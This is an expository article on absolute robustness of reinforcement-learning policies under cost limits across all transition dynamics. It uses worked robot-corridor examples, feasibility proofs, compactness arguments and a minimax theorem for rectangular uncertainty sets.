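# Absolute robustness of policies across all transition dynamics, and why it is usually infeasible

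## Policies, cost limits and the definition of absolute robustness

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. Engineers often want a policy that earns a high reward while keeping some cost, such as time spent in danger or energy drawn from a battery, under a fixed limit. The same action can have different results in different environments, so a policy that stays under the limit in one environment may exceed it in another. A policy is absolutely robust if it stays under the limit in every environment where it might be used, however much the environment's behaviour differs from what the policy was trained on.

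Few policies are absolutely robust, and often none can be. Each environment has its own set of policies that respect the cost limit, and an absolutely robust policy has to belong to all of these sets. Even if each set contains many policies, the sets may have none in common.

### A robot with a hazard to avoid

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward or cost for each step, and transition dynamics, written P, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier in the history.

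An inspection robot in a factory starts at a crossing and turns into the left or right corridor. One step later it is either on clear floor or in a hot zone, which is the hazard state, and one step after that it is back at the crossing and chooses again. Each step in the hot zone costs 1, and every other step costs nothing. The left corridor leads into the hot zone with probability 0.1 and the right with probability 0.3. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a similar three-state layout with a reward for the good state instead of a cost for the bad one, and notes that the theory is the same under either convention.

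A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, so for the robot it is a single number x, the probability of turning left at the crossing. An adaptive policy also depends on the history. For example, the robot might switch corridors whenever its last trip ended in the hot zone.

The expected cost of policy π in environment P is

J(π, P) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

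where c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs at successive steps, and E is the average over all the runs that π and P can produce together. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later costs count for less. There is a more concrete reading, which goes back to the first years of the theory: 1 − γ is the chance that the process stops after any given step. With γ = 0.9, the robot has a one-in-ten chance of shutting down after each step, and J is the average number of steps it spends in the hot zone before it does.

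The robot can be in the hot zone only at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. If each trip ends there with probability q, the expected cost is q(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = qγ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74q. The expected cost is therefore 0.47 for always turning left and 1.42 for always turning right.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost limit, ε. The task, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, is to maximize expected discounted reward among the policies whose expected discounted cost is at most ε. Those policies make up the feasible set of the environment:

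F(P) = all policies π with J(π, P) ≤ ε

Let the robot's limit be ε = 1, an average of one step in the hot zone per run. A memoryless policy ends a trip in the hot zone with probability q = 0.3 − 0.2x, and it meets the limit if q is at most 0.211. It must therefore turn left with probability x of at least 4/9. Reward is used only to choose among the policies in F(P), and if that set is empty, there is no policy to choose. Absolute robustness therefore concerns only the cost limit.

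### Environments that differ from the one in training

So far P has been known and fixed. The nominal environment, P₀, is the one in which a policy trained or the one its designers modelled. A mismatched environment has the same states, actions and costs but different transition dynamics.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) lists three causes of mismatch: environments that change over time, simulators that only approximate the real system, and adversarial attacks. Scarce data is another. Suppose the factory's engineers watched 50 trips down the left corridor and 5 of them ended in the hot zone. They would estimate the probability at 0.1, but if it were really 0.15, they would still see five or fewer such trips more than one time in five. Grand-Clément warns that a policy's value can depend on such estimates in a complicated way, so a policy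 that performs well under the estimated dynamics may not perform well under dynamics close to them.

Suppose contractors move a furnace from the right side of the factory to the left, and the two corridors swap probabilities. We call the new environment P₁.

| Memoryless policy | J in P₀ | J in P₁ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.47 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Left half the time | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
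| Always right | 1.42 | 0.47 | 1.42 |

The policy that was safest in the old layout exceeds the limit by about 40 per cent in the new one. A policy that turns left half the time has a cost of 0.95 in either layout, so it is in both F(P₀) and F(P₁). Every memoryless policy with x between 4/9 and 5/9 is also in both sets.

### The definition in three forms

Absolute robustness asks for this kind of shared membership over all environments. A policy π is absolutely robust if

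J(π, P) ≤ ε for every P

where P ranges over all possible transition dynamics on the given states and actions. Since F(P) contains exactly the policies with J(π, P) ≤ ε, the condition in terms of sets is

π ∈ ⋂ F(P), the intersection running over every P

and in terms of the worst case it is

max J(π, P) ≤ ε, the maximum running over every P

The first and third forms are equivalent. A policy that stays within ε in every environment stays within it in the worst one, and if the cost in the worst environment is at most ε, so is the cost in every other. NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization*, a reference page on optimization under uncertainty, gives the same equivalence for linear constraints with uncertain coefficients. With finitely many states and actions, a worst environment always exists. J varies continuously with P, and the set of all transition dynamics is closed and bounded, so J reaches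 its maximum. Grand-Clément proves this for any compact set of dynamics.

Researchers mostly work with the worst-case form, because it turns a list of infinitely many conditions into one number per policy. It also has a reading as a game. The designer commits to a policy, and an adversary who has seen the policy then picks the P that does it most harm. The adversary picks once and keeps P fixed for the whole run, while the policy, if it is adaptive, may respond to what happens along the way. Grand-Clément shows that some policy always achieves the best possible worst case, though it may have to be an adaptive one. An absolutely robust policy therefore exists exactly when

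min over π of max over P of J(π, P) ≤ ε

The worst environment depends on the policy. P₁ is worse than P₀ for a robot that always turns left, while P₀ is worse for a robot that always turns right. Sun and colleagues treat this as a main difficulty in designing algorithms, because the worst-case dynamics may change each time the policy improves, and the dynamics that are worst for the reward may differ from those that are worst for the constraint.

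Their constraint sets a minimum discounted utility, d, where the robot's sets a maximum cost, ε. The cost limit can be converted into a utility limit by giving the robot a utility of 1 for every step outside the hot zone and 0 for every step inside it. The discount weights over a whole run add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so an expected cost of at most 1 is the same requirement as an expected utility of at least 9.

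### One policy for all environments, or one for each

Absolute robustness requires one policy that meets the limit in every environment, so the sets F(P) must all share at least one member. A much weaker requirement is that each environment has some policy that meets the limit, possibly a different one each time. This requirement is met when every F(P) has at least one member.

If the robot's limit is tightened from 1 to 0.9 and only the two layouts are considered, each layout still has a policy that satisfies the limit: always turning left in P₀ and always turning right in P₁. But no memoryless policy satisfies it in both, because x would have to be at least 0.55 for P₀ and at most 0.45 for P₁. In general, the weaker requirement can be met when ε is at least the cost of the best policy in the hardest environment, here 0.47. The stronger one can be met when ε is at least the best worst-case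 cost, which is 0.95 here for memoryless policies. The best worst-case cost is never lower than the cost of the best policy in the hardest environment. A robot that remembers where its earlier trips ended can lower its worst-case cost somewhat, but not to 0.47, because it must make its first choice without knowing the layout.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) builds the weaker requirement into training. It counts an environment as feasible if the best policy for that environment can reach a threshold return, and it trains the adversary that selects training environments to stay within the feasible ones. In the notation used here, an environment P is feasible exactly when F(P) is not empty. This filter removes environments where no policy can succeed, such as a factory in which a fire has made both corridors lead straight into the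 hot zone. It does not resolve the conflict between P₀ and P₁, which both pass the filter easily. Absolute robustness can therefore fail either because some environment is infeasible or because no single policy works in all of them, even though each is feasible.

A requirement between these two is also possible. *Min-max-min robustness* (2014), a paper on combinatorial optimization, computes a fixed number of solutions in advance and uses the best one once the scenario is known. Two stored policies would be enough for the robot's two layouts, and the cost would be 0.47 in each. However, someone must tell the robot which layout it is in before it sets off, which absolute robustness does not allow.

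### Absolute and bounded robustness

Engineers usually choose an uncertainty set, a collection of environments over which the guarantee should hold, rather than prepare for every possible P. Bounded robustness requires π to lie in F(P) for every P in this set. It reduces to the ordinary cost limit if the set contains only the nominal environment, and becomes absolute robustness if the set contains all transition dynamics. Enlarging the set can remove policies that meet the requirement but cannot add any.

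Grand-Clément's simplest uncertainty set contains all dynamics in which every transition probability lies within a fixed distance of its estimate, and the distance can be smaller for transitions observed more often. For the robot, let each corridor's hazard probability vary by up to r around its nominal value, independently of the other corridor (an assumption called rectangularity). Always turning left then has a worst-case cost of 4.74 × (0.1 + r), which stays within the limit of 1 if r is at most about 0.11. This policy is robust to a doubling of the left corridor's hazard probability, but not to the furnace, which raises it from 0.1 to 0.3.

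The discount factor strongly affects how quickly a guarantee weakens as the set of dynamics grows. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) studies a learner whose dynamics differ from those of the expert it imitates. One term in its bound on the learner's loss is the distance between the learner's and the expert's dynamics multiplied by γR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward available in a step. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 90R, so a distance of 0.01 adds 0.9R to the bound. Bounds of this type are pessimistic. In the robot's case, changing a hazard probability by 0.01 changes the cost by at most 0.05, because every trip ends back at the crossing, which limits how much errors can build up.

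*Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) uses "bounded robustness" to mean resistance to noise in the states the policy observes, while the environment's dynamics stay the same. A policy that takes the same action everywhere is perfectly robust in that sense because it ignores the state. Always turning left is such a policy, but it still fails in the furnace example.

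In robust discrete optimization, a branch of operations research, "absolute robustness" is a name for the minimax criterion, which selects the solution with the lowest worst-case cost. Kouvelis and Yu's *Robust Discrete Optimization and Its Applications* (1997) recommends decisions that hedge against the worst contingency that may arise. The word "absolute" distinguishes the minimax criterion from regret, which is relative. Regret robustness, as *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) defines it, minimizes the largest gap between a solution's performance and the best possible performance in the same scenario. A factory with both corridors on fire adds nothing to the robot's regret, since no policy could have done better there, but the robot's full cost still counts against a fixed cost limit. Absolute robustness as a property of policies requires a policy's worst-case cost to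 stay within that limit, and there may be no policy that achieves this. The minimax criterion still selects a policy in that case, because it only ranks policies by their worst-case cost.

The closest concept to absolute robustness in operations research is strict robustness. *A biobjective approach to robustness based on location planning* (2016) traces this idea to Soyster's work of 1973 and applies the term to a solution that satisfies the constraints in every scenario of the uncertainty set. Often no strictly robust solution exists, or all of them perform considerably worse than a nominal solution would, and the paper says the field developed less conservative concepts in response. The same problems therefore arise outside reinforcement learning, although sequential decisions add the chance to learn about the environment while acting in it.

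### Limits on the average and limits on every run

J is an average, so a policy can satisfy a limit on J even if some of its runs go badly. The robot that turns left half the time has an expected cost of 0.95, but in 4 per cent of its runs the first two trips both end in the hot zone, and the discounted cost of those two visits alone is 0.9 + 0.73 = 1.63. Liu and colleagues call such a limit soft because it allows very costly events if they are rare enough.

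Liu and colleagues call a limit hard when ε equals the lowest cost that any run can have, which is usually zero. The average can then meet the limit only if essentially every run does. With a limit of zero, the robot must never enter the hot zone, and neither layout of the factory has a policy that achieves this. They also describe limits on the cost of a whole trajectory, which need not be a sum of costs at each step. These limits also apply to an average over runs.

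A stricter requirement is that every possible run cost at most ε, for some ε above zero. A policy that meets it also keeps the expected cost J at or below ε, but a policy can meet the limit on J even if some runs cost more than ε. So wherever absolute robustness is impossible for the expected cost, it is also impossible for a run-by-run limit at the same ε. A run-by-run limit depends only on which transitions are possible. Raising the left corridor's hazard probability from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore doesn't affect whether a policy meets it, but raising another transition's probability from zero to one in a million may make the policy violate it. The first change matters for an expected-cost limit, while the second has almost no effect.

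### Where the question arises

Constrained reinforcement learning, which imposed cost limits but took the environment as fixed, developed mostly separately from robust reinforcement learning, which has been active since the mid-2000s and let the environment vary but was mainly concerned with reward. Robust constrained reinforcement learning combines the two. Sun and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue drone that has to return and recharge before its battery runs out, and they require the constraint to hold in every environment in the uncertainty set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) also requires all constraints to hold in the worst case while it optimizes the worst-case reward. Both start from a given uncertainty set, so they seek robustness only within that set.

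Research that combines robustness with constraints is young. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes its theory as less developed than that of either robust or constrained Markov decision processes. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) still found little work of any kind on the multi-agent case, and in *Robust Constrained Markov Games* they offered the first framework for it that covers both uncertain dynamics and constraints.

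The question also comes up when nobody has written the constraint down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraint from the behaviour of experts, assuming they respect it, and then trains a policy to obey the inferred constraint. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification*, showed that a discrepancy between the training and deployment environments can make the inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. They posed the problem of robust constraint inference and proposed an algorithm that models the misspecified dynamics as an opponent.

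There is some disagreement over how well a learned constraint should transfer to new settings. Liu and colleagues argue that it transfers better than a learned penalty. In their example, the shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain state, while the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The experts always take the second path. A learner could conclude that the state is forbidden, or that entering it carries a penalty slightly larger than 1. If the reward for the second path later falls a little, the penalty is no longer enough to keep the learner out of the state, but the prohibition still is. Liu and colleagues say that the prohibition would hold under any transition dynamics, but their example changes only the rewards and assumes that the learner has identified the right state to forbid.

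*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) disputes that assumption. It finds that these methods tend to recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which is larger than the set of true failures. That set depends on the dynamics, so the learned constraint is harder to transfer to a system with different dynamics. The definition of absolute robustness assumes that costs are known and the same in every environment, and a constraint learned this way may not satisfy even that. A program that learned from an expert who took only the left corridor in the old layout could reasonably infer that the right corridor is off limits. After the furnace moves, a policy that perfectly obeys this constraint turns left every time, at a cost of 1.42.

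## Small examples and a direct proof that no policy may satisfy every environment

In the furnace example, the robot returned to the crossing after every trip, so a wrong turn put it in the hot zone for at most one step before it could choose again. If a wrong turn is permanent, two environments are enough to rule out every policy, including adaptive ones, even with cost limits that would be easy to meet in either environment alone.

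### Two environments with the hazard swapped

Suppose the factory fits both corridors with doors that lock behind the robot. One corridor now ends in a hot room, where every step costs 1, and the other in a cool room, where steps cost 0. The left corridor leads to the hot room in environment A, and the right corridor does in environment B.

A robot that turns the wrong way enters the hot room at step 1 and stays there, at a cost of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9. If a policy turns left with probability p, its expected costs are

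J(π, A) = 9p

J(π, B) = 9(1 − p)

If the robot knows which environment it is in, the task is trivial because it can turn towards the cool room, which incurs no penalty. Otherwise, it has to find one value of p that works in both environments.

| Cost limit ε | F(A) | F(B) | Policies in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p at most 1/3 | p at least 2/3 | None |
| 4.5 | p at most 1/2 | p at least 1/2 | p = 1/2 |
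| 6 | p at most 2/3 | p at least 1/3 | p from 1/3 to 2/3 |

At a limit of 3, the two feasible sets have no policy in common. The gap between them narrows as the limit rises, and a common policy first appears at 4.5.

A quicker way to find the 4.5 is to average the two costs. They always add up to 9, so their average is 4.5 whatever p is, and the larger of two numbers is never below their average. The same argument works for any list of environments with weights that add up to 1. No policy's worst-case cost is below the lowest weighted-average cost that any policy can achieve. Bordais and Raskin (2026) proved in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* that the best bound of this kind is exact for parity objectives, which depend on the states a run visits infinitely often. For these objectives, the success probability that a controller can guarantee in the worst environment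 equals the best average it can reach under the least favourable weights.

A robot that always turns left, or always right, has a worst-case cost of 9. Tossing a coin halves the worst-case expected cost to 4.5, but half the robot's runs still have a cost of 9, and the other half have a cost of 0. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014), which introduced decision processes with a list of possible environments, gives an example with the same structure, in which only a randomizing policy reaches the target with probability one half in both environments. One of the paper's motivating cases is a treatment guideline for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart.

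Memory does not help either. When the robot makes its choice, its history contains only the crossing in both A and B, so an adaptive policy also turns left with the same probability p in both. One step later, the robot can identify the environment from the room it is in, but by then no action makes a difference. The losses are again 9p and 9(1 − p). An adaptive policy gains only if it can learn something before the irreversible step or, as in the furnace example, recover from a mistake.

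Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, called this example "Heaven&Hell". An agent's first output decides whether it receives a credit of 1 or 0 in every later cycle, and the good output is different in each of two environments. An agent that fixes its first output in advance earns full credit in one environment and none in the other, so no single system does well in both. Hutter proposed counting the agent's wrong decisions instead of the credit it loses. A wrong first output is then one error, however long the agent goes without credit, and this seemed fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose well. A cost limit cannot be relaxed in this way if the costs stand for real damage. The robot in the hot room has made only one mistake, but its expected cost from then on is still far above the limit.

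Another response is to give the agent more information. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour, which is dangerous when some errors are permanent. Their agent can ask a mentor questions and apply what it learns to similar states. They proved that its number of questions and its regret, which is how far it falls short of a reference policy, both grow more slowly than the time it spends acting. At the robot's crossing, one question would reduce the cost to zero in both environments. But the mentor's answer differs between A and B, so it gives the robot exactly the information it lacks in the original problem.

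### Allowing every possible environment

Absolute robustness covers every possible environment, not only A and B. A simple formula gives a memoryless policy's cost in the worst environment.

Let c(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s, and let c_π(s) be the average of c(s, a) over the actions that policy π takes in s. At step 0 the agent is in its starting state s₀ and pays c_π(s₀) on average, whatever the environment, because no transition has happened yet. At every later step it pays on average at most M, the highest value of c_π(s) in any state. Adding up the discounted costs gives

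J(π, P) ≤ c_π(s₀) + γM + γ²M + … = c_π(s₀) + γM/(1 − γ)

One environment reaches this bound. Take a state where c_π(s) equals M, and let every action in every state lead there with certainty. The agent arrives at step 1, never leaves, and pays M on average at each step from then on. The worst-case cost is therefore

max over P of J(π, P) = c_π(s₀) + γ/(1 − γ) × max over s of c_π(s)

The same result follows from a well-known uncertainty set. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, let the next state follow the nominal dynamics with probability 1 − R and an arbitrary distribution, chosen by an adversary, with probability R. The worst-case cost from a state is then its immediate cost plus γ times a mixture: R times the cost from the worst state, and 1 − R times the average cost under the nominal dynamics. At R = 1 the nominal dynamics disappear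 from the mixture and every environment is possible. If V(s) is the worst-case cost from state s, this leaves

V(s) = c_π(s) + γ × max over s′ of V(s′)

Taking the maximum over s on both sides shows that the largest V is M/(1 − γ), and substituting this back into the equation at the starting state gives the formula above. Wang and Zou also let the adversary choose new dynamics at every step. Over the full set of environments, this does not help the adversary, because one fixed environment already does the most harm possible.

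In the robot's case the costs depend only on the state, so c_π(s) is the same for every policy and the formula no longer depends on the policy. Starting from the crossing, with a hazard that costs 1 per step and γ = 0.9, every policy has a worst-case cost of 9. This includes adaptive policies, since the worst environment puts the robot in the hazard whatever it does. No limit ε can therefore separate good policies from bad ones. If ε is below 9, no policy is absolutely robust, and if it is 9 or more, every policy is, because no run from the crossing can cost more than 9.

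*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (2021), which develops an algorithm for exploring unknown states under a cost budget, reaches a similar conclusion about its worst-case model. If the uncertainty set is too broad, a policy that satisfies the constraint is guaranteed to exist only if the constraint is trivial, for instance because every path leads back to known states before the budget runs out.

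If costs also depend on the action, the policy matters again. Suppose the robot has a heat shield, and a step in the hot room costs 0.3 with the shield closed and 1 with it open. A robot that closes the shield whenever it is in the hot room has a worst-case cost of 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, which meets a limit of 3 in every environment.

The general rule is to take the cheapest action in each state. No policy has a lower worst-case cost, and this holds for adaptive policies too. Whatever the agent remembers, an environment can hold it in the state whose cheapest action is the most expensive, and there it pays at least that much at every step. So an absolutely robust policy exists exactly when

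min over a of c(s₀, a) + γ/(1 − γ) × max over s of min over a of c(s, a) ≤ ε

If this condition fails, no policy can meet the cost limit in the environment that holds the agent in that worst state. So when all dynamics are allowed and the only requirement is a cost limit, absolute robustness fails only because at least one environment is infeasible, never because individually feasible environments conflict. This agrees with a duality theorem that Wang and Zou take from earlier work on robust decision processes. When the dynamics at each state-action pair can vary independently, the best worst-case cost equals the cost of the best policy in the hardest environment.

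If the designer discards the infeasible environments, the conflict returns because A and B both remain, and no policy satisfies both at a limit of 3.

### The policy that does nothing

If every state has an action with zero cost, the left-hand side of the existence condition is zero, and a policy that always takes such an action is absolutely robust at any limit, including zero. For example, a machine whose only cost is the energy its motors draw can switch them off in any state, and doing so has zero cost under any dynamics.

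This exception occurs in practice. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) train an agent to be safe in simulation and then use it to guide a second agent in an environment with different dynamics. They observe that in many environments doing nothing is safe under all the dynamics they consider, but that the second agent can't learn anything from a guide that does nothing. An agent trained only to respect the constraint would probably learn to do nothing, so they give it an extra reward for moving.

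The exception applies only if the free action is free in every state. The robot has no such action. Standing still costs nothing at the crossing, but it costs 1 per step in the hot room. Standing still also doesn't keep the robot at the crossing in every environment, because the set of all dynamics includes a factory where the floor is a conveyor belt that runs into the hot room. Zubia and colleagues have in mind changes to properties such as friction and mass, and a robot that stands still on a slippery floor generally stays where it is. When the hazard is a place, doing nothing is safe only if the dynamics are restricted in a way like this. Zubia and colleagues also note that a safe policy may not exist if the range of dynamics is too large.

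Even where doing nothing incurs no penalty, a reward requirement usually rules it out. Suppose a policy must achieve an expected discounted reward of at least d, with d above zero, in every environment, and only reaching the goal gives a reward. The set of all dynamics includes an environment in which every action leads back to the starting state. The agent never reaches the goal there, so every policy gets zero reward and none meets the requirement, however small d is.

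The requirement also causes trouble across manageable environments, so the problem remains even if we exclude this one as hopeless. We can extend the locked-corridor example by giving a reward of 1 for each step in the cool room and adding a third action, waiting at the crossing, which has no cost or reward. If the cost limit is the only requirement, waiting forever is now acceptable in both A and B.

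To see what a reward requirement does, let u be the discounted probability that the robot turns left, which is the chance that it does so at step 0, plus γ times the chance at step 1, and so on. Let v be the same quantity for turning right. The robot leaves the crossing at most once, so u + v is at most 1. The robot learns nothing about the environment by waiting, so u and v are the same in A and B, even for an adaptive policy.

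| Environment | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (hot room on the left) | 9u | 9v |
| B (hot room on the right) | 9v | 9u |

The reward in each environment equals the cost in the other. With a cost limit of 3, neither u nor v can exceed 1/3, so the robot cannot guarantee a reward above 3. If the designer requires a reward of 4 in both environments, no policy meets the requirement, although a robot that knew its environment could earn 9 at no cost. Raising the cost limit raises the guaranteed reward by the same amount until both reach 4.5, where the robot never waits and turns each way half the time.

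### A finite list of conflicting environments

In the examples so far, one or two environments have been enough to show that no policy works. A designer may have infinitely many environments in mind, such as one for every hazard probability in some range. With finitely many states and actions, if no memoryless policy meets the limit in every environment of such a collection, then the same is true of some finite subset of it.

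The proof depends on compactness. A set is compact if every family of open sets that covers it has a finite subfamily that also covers it.

1. A memoryless policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. With finitely many states and actions, these lists form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space, and such sets are compact.
2. For each environment P, let U(P) be the set of policies that break the limit there, so that J(π, P) > ε. Because J varies continuously with the policy, a policy that breaks the limit in P still breaks it after a small enough change. This makes U(P) an open set.
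3. Suppose no policy meets the limit everywhere. Then every policy breaks it somewhere and so belongs to at least one U(P). Together the sets U(P) cover all the policies.
4. By compactness, finitely many of them, U(Q₁), …, U(Qₙ), cover all the policies too. Every policy therefore breaks the limit in at least one of the environments Q₁, …, Qₙ.

The argument extends to adaptive policies, which have a separate set of action probabilities for each possible history. Although there are infinitely many histories, Grand-Clément shows that the set of these policies is still compact if two policies count as close when their probabilities are similar at each fixed history. The discounted cost is still continuous under this definition because discounting makes the distant future negligible.

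Without discounting, continuity can fail. Bordais and Raskin describe a game in which a player draws cards from a deck of two types, one twice as common as the other, and may guess at any time which type is more common. The player can bring the probability of winning as close to 1 as desired by drawing for longer before guessing. But no policy reaches 1, because a guess after any finite number of draws can be wrong, and a player who draws forever never wins.

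The number of actions has to be finite as well. A crossing with infinitely many locked corridors, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, shows why. In environment n, corridors 1 to n lead to the hot room and all the others lead to the cool room. For any finite list of these environments, the robot can achieve zero cost by taking a corridor numbered higher than every environment on the list. But no policy works for all of them. Whatever probabilities the robot gives to the corridors, the total probability of the first n approaches 1 as n grows, so the cost in environment n approaches 9.

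The list may need more than two environments. Suppose the crossing has three locked corridors, only one of which safely leads to the cool room, and the safe corridor is different in each of three environments. For any two of these environments, a robot that chooses equally between their two safe corridors has a cost of 4.5 in each. For all three, the best it can do is take each corridor with probability 1/3, which gives a cost of 9 × 2/3 = 6. If the limit is 5, some policy satisfies each pair of environments but none satisfies all three, so an engineer who checked them only in pairs would miss the conflict. With k corridors, one of them safe, the lowest possible worst-case cost is 9(1 − 1/k), or 8.1 for ten corridors.

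If no policy for a single choice among k actions satisfies every environment, a list of at most k environments is enough to prove it. This follows from Helly's theorem on intersections of convex sets, because the costs are linear in the action probabilities and the feasible sets are therefore convex. When a memoryless policy makes choices in several states, its cost is no longer linear in those probabilities and the feasible sets need not be convex, so this bound may not hold.

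Compactness proves that the list exists but gives no method for finding it. Even checking a given list can be hard. Raskin and Sankur proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether one policy reaches a target with the required probability in each of two environments, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their result holds for both memoryless and adaptive policies, even when a run can never return to a state it has left.

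### Which policies and environments the proofs cover

Each of these proofs applies to a particular class of policies and a particular class of environments, and changing either class can reverse the result. The two layouts in the furnace example prove only that no memoryless policy meets a limit of 0.9 in both. An adaptive policy can meet it. The robot tosses a coin to choose its first corridor, switches for good if that trip ends in the hot zone, and otherwise stays with its choice. In either layout, its first trip ends in the hot zone with probability 0.2 and each later trip with probability 0.18, which gives an expected cost of 0.87.

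Much research on robust constrained problems considers only memoryless policies. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows that this restriction can make an agent do worse when it maximizes reward under a cost limit, even if the dynamics in different states vary independently. In its counterexample, two routes lead to the same state, and a memoryless policy must behave the same way there whichever route the agent took. The paper fixes this by adding a running total of the utility collected so far to the state. The results for the locked corridors and for the set of all dynamics, however, also hold for adaptive policies.

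The choice of environments is easier to dispute. The environment that produces the worst-case cost of 9 moves the robot from anywhere in the factory to the hazard in one step, whatever the robot does. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rules out such jumps in its uncertainty set by restricting the adversary to moves between neighbouring states, on the grounds that a state far from the hazard should not be assigned the hazard's cost.

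Moving the hazard farther away doesn't make the choice of policy matter if the environment can still move the robot to any neighbouring state regardless of its action. Every policy then has the same worst-case cost, γᵏ/(1 − γ), where k is the number of steps to the hazard. With a cost limit of 3 and γ = 0.9, every policy fails at 11 steps and passes at 12. The choice of policy matters only if the robot's actions have some influence on where it goes. They do in the paper's uncertainty set, which gives the adversary control over only part of each transition.

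A and B need no such jumps, and locked doors are common. The pair is special because the two environments look identical until the robot has made a choice it cannot undo. If the robot could read a thermometer at each door before choosing, it would be in a different state in A than in B, and a single memoryless policy, "take the cooler corridor", would incur no loss in either.

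## Theorems on when one fixed policy can serve a whole set of environments

When all dynamics are allowed, absolute robustness fails because there is at least one environment in which no policy succeeds. With only the two locked-corridor environments, A and B, it fails because the environments conflict, meaning that each has a policy that succeeds but no single policy succeeds in both. Checking environments one at a time will find one where every policy fails, but it can miss a conflict. For one large class of uncertainty sets with a single cost limit, conflicts never occur, so checking each environment separately is enough.

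### Rectangular uncertainty sets

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if an adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of its choices in other states. It is sa-rectangular if the adversary can also choose independently for each action within a state. Grand-Clément gives an equivalent test for s-rectangularity. Any environment that copies its transitions out of some states from one member of the set, and out of the remaining states from another, must also be in the set.

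The set in which each corridor's hazard probability varies by up to r is sa-rectangular. The pair A and B is s-rectangular because only the transitions out of the crossing differ between them, but it is not sa-rectangular because exactly one of the two corridors is hot in each environment.

Uncertainty about a physical quantity usually has neither property. If an engineer doesn't know how slippery the factory floor is, the same unknown number affects the transitions out of every state. The set of environments then excludes a factory that is slippery in one half and dry in the other, so the set fails Grand-Clément's test.

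### The minimax theorem for policies and environments

When the designer chooses the policy first, the result is the lowest worst-case cost that any policy can achieve. Letting the adversary choose the environment first gives the cost of the best policy in the hardest environment, which is never higher and often lower.

Grand-Clément proves that the order makes no difference if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, convex and compact, the states and actions are finite in number, and costs are discounted:

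min over π of max over P of J(π, P) = max over P of min over π of J(π, P)

A set of environments is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, where a mixture of two environments averages their transition probabilities with fixed weights. Under these conditions, some memoryless policy achieves the minimum on the left, and no adaptive policy does better.

This settles feasibility for one cost limit. If every F(P) is nonempty, then the best policy in each environment costs at most ε, so the right-hand side is at most ε. The left-hand side is then also at most ε, so some memoryless policy meets the limit in every environment of the set.

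The classical minimax theorem requires a function that is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's. J is generally neither, because a change in the transitions compounds over many steps. The proof avoids this problem by treating one state at a time.

1. Guess the worst-case cost V(s) from each state s. At a given state, the designer picks action probabilities and the adversary picks transitions. The outcome is the immediate cost plus γ times the average of V over the next states. It is linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed, and both players choose from convex sets, so the classical theorem applies to this one-state game.
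2. Replace each V(s) with the value of its one-state game, and repeat. Each round shrinks the distance between any two sets of guesses by a factor of γ or more, so the guesses converge to a single V.
3. Collect the adversary's best choices from all the one-state games. Because the set is rectangular, together they form one environment P* that belongs to it. The designer's best choices form one memoryless policy π*. Neither player can gain by departing from this pair, so J(π*, P*) equals both sides of the equation.

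The policy π* may have to randomize. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, the best memoryless policy takes one of its actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, even though every number in the problem is rational. If the set is sa-rectangular, π* can be chosen to be deterministic.

The theorem assumes that the environment stays fixed during a run. In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) treat the environment as the second player in a game and let it change the dynamics at every step. They prove that, for a large class of sa-rectangular sets with undiscounted objectives, a changing environment can do no more harm than a fixed one.

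### Sets that are not convex or not rectangular

The pair A and B meets every condition of the theorem except convexity. The lowest worst-case cost that any policy achieves over the pair is 4.5, while a robot that knows its environment has a cost of 0. Adding all mixtures of A and B makes the set convex. In the half-and-half mixture, either corridor leads to the hot room with probability 1/2, so every policy has a cost of 4.5. If the limit is 3, no single policy meets it in both A and B, and no policy at all meets it in the half-and-half mixture.

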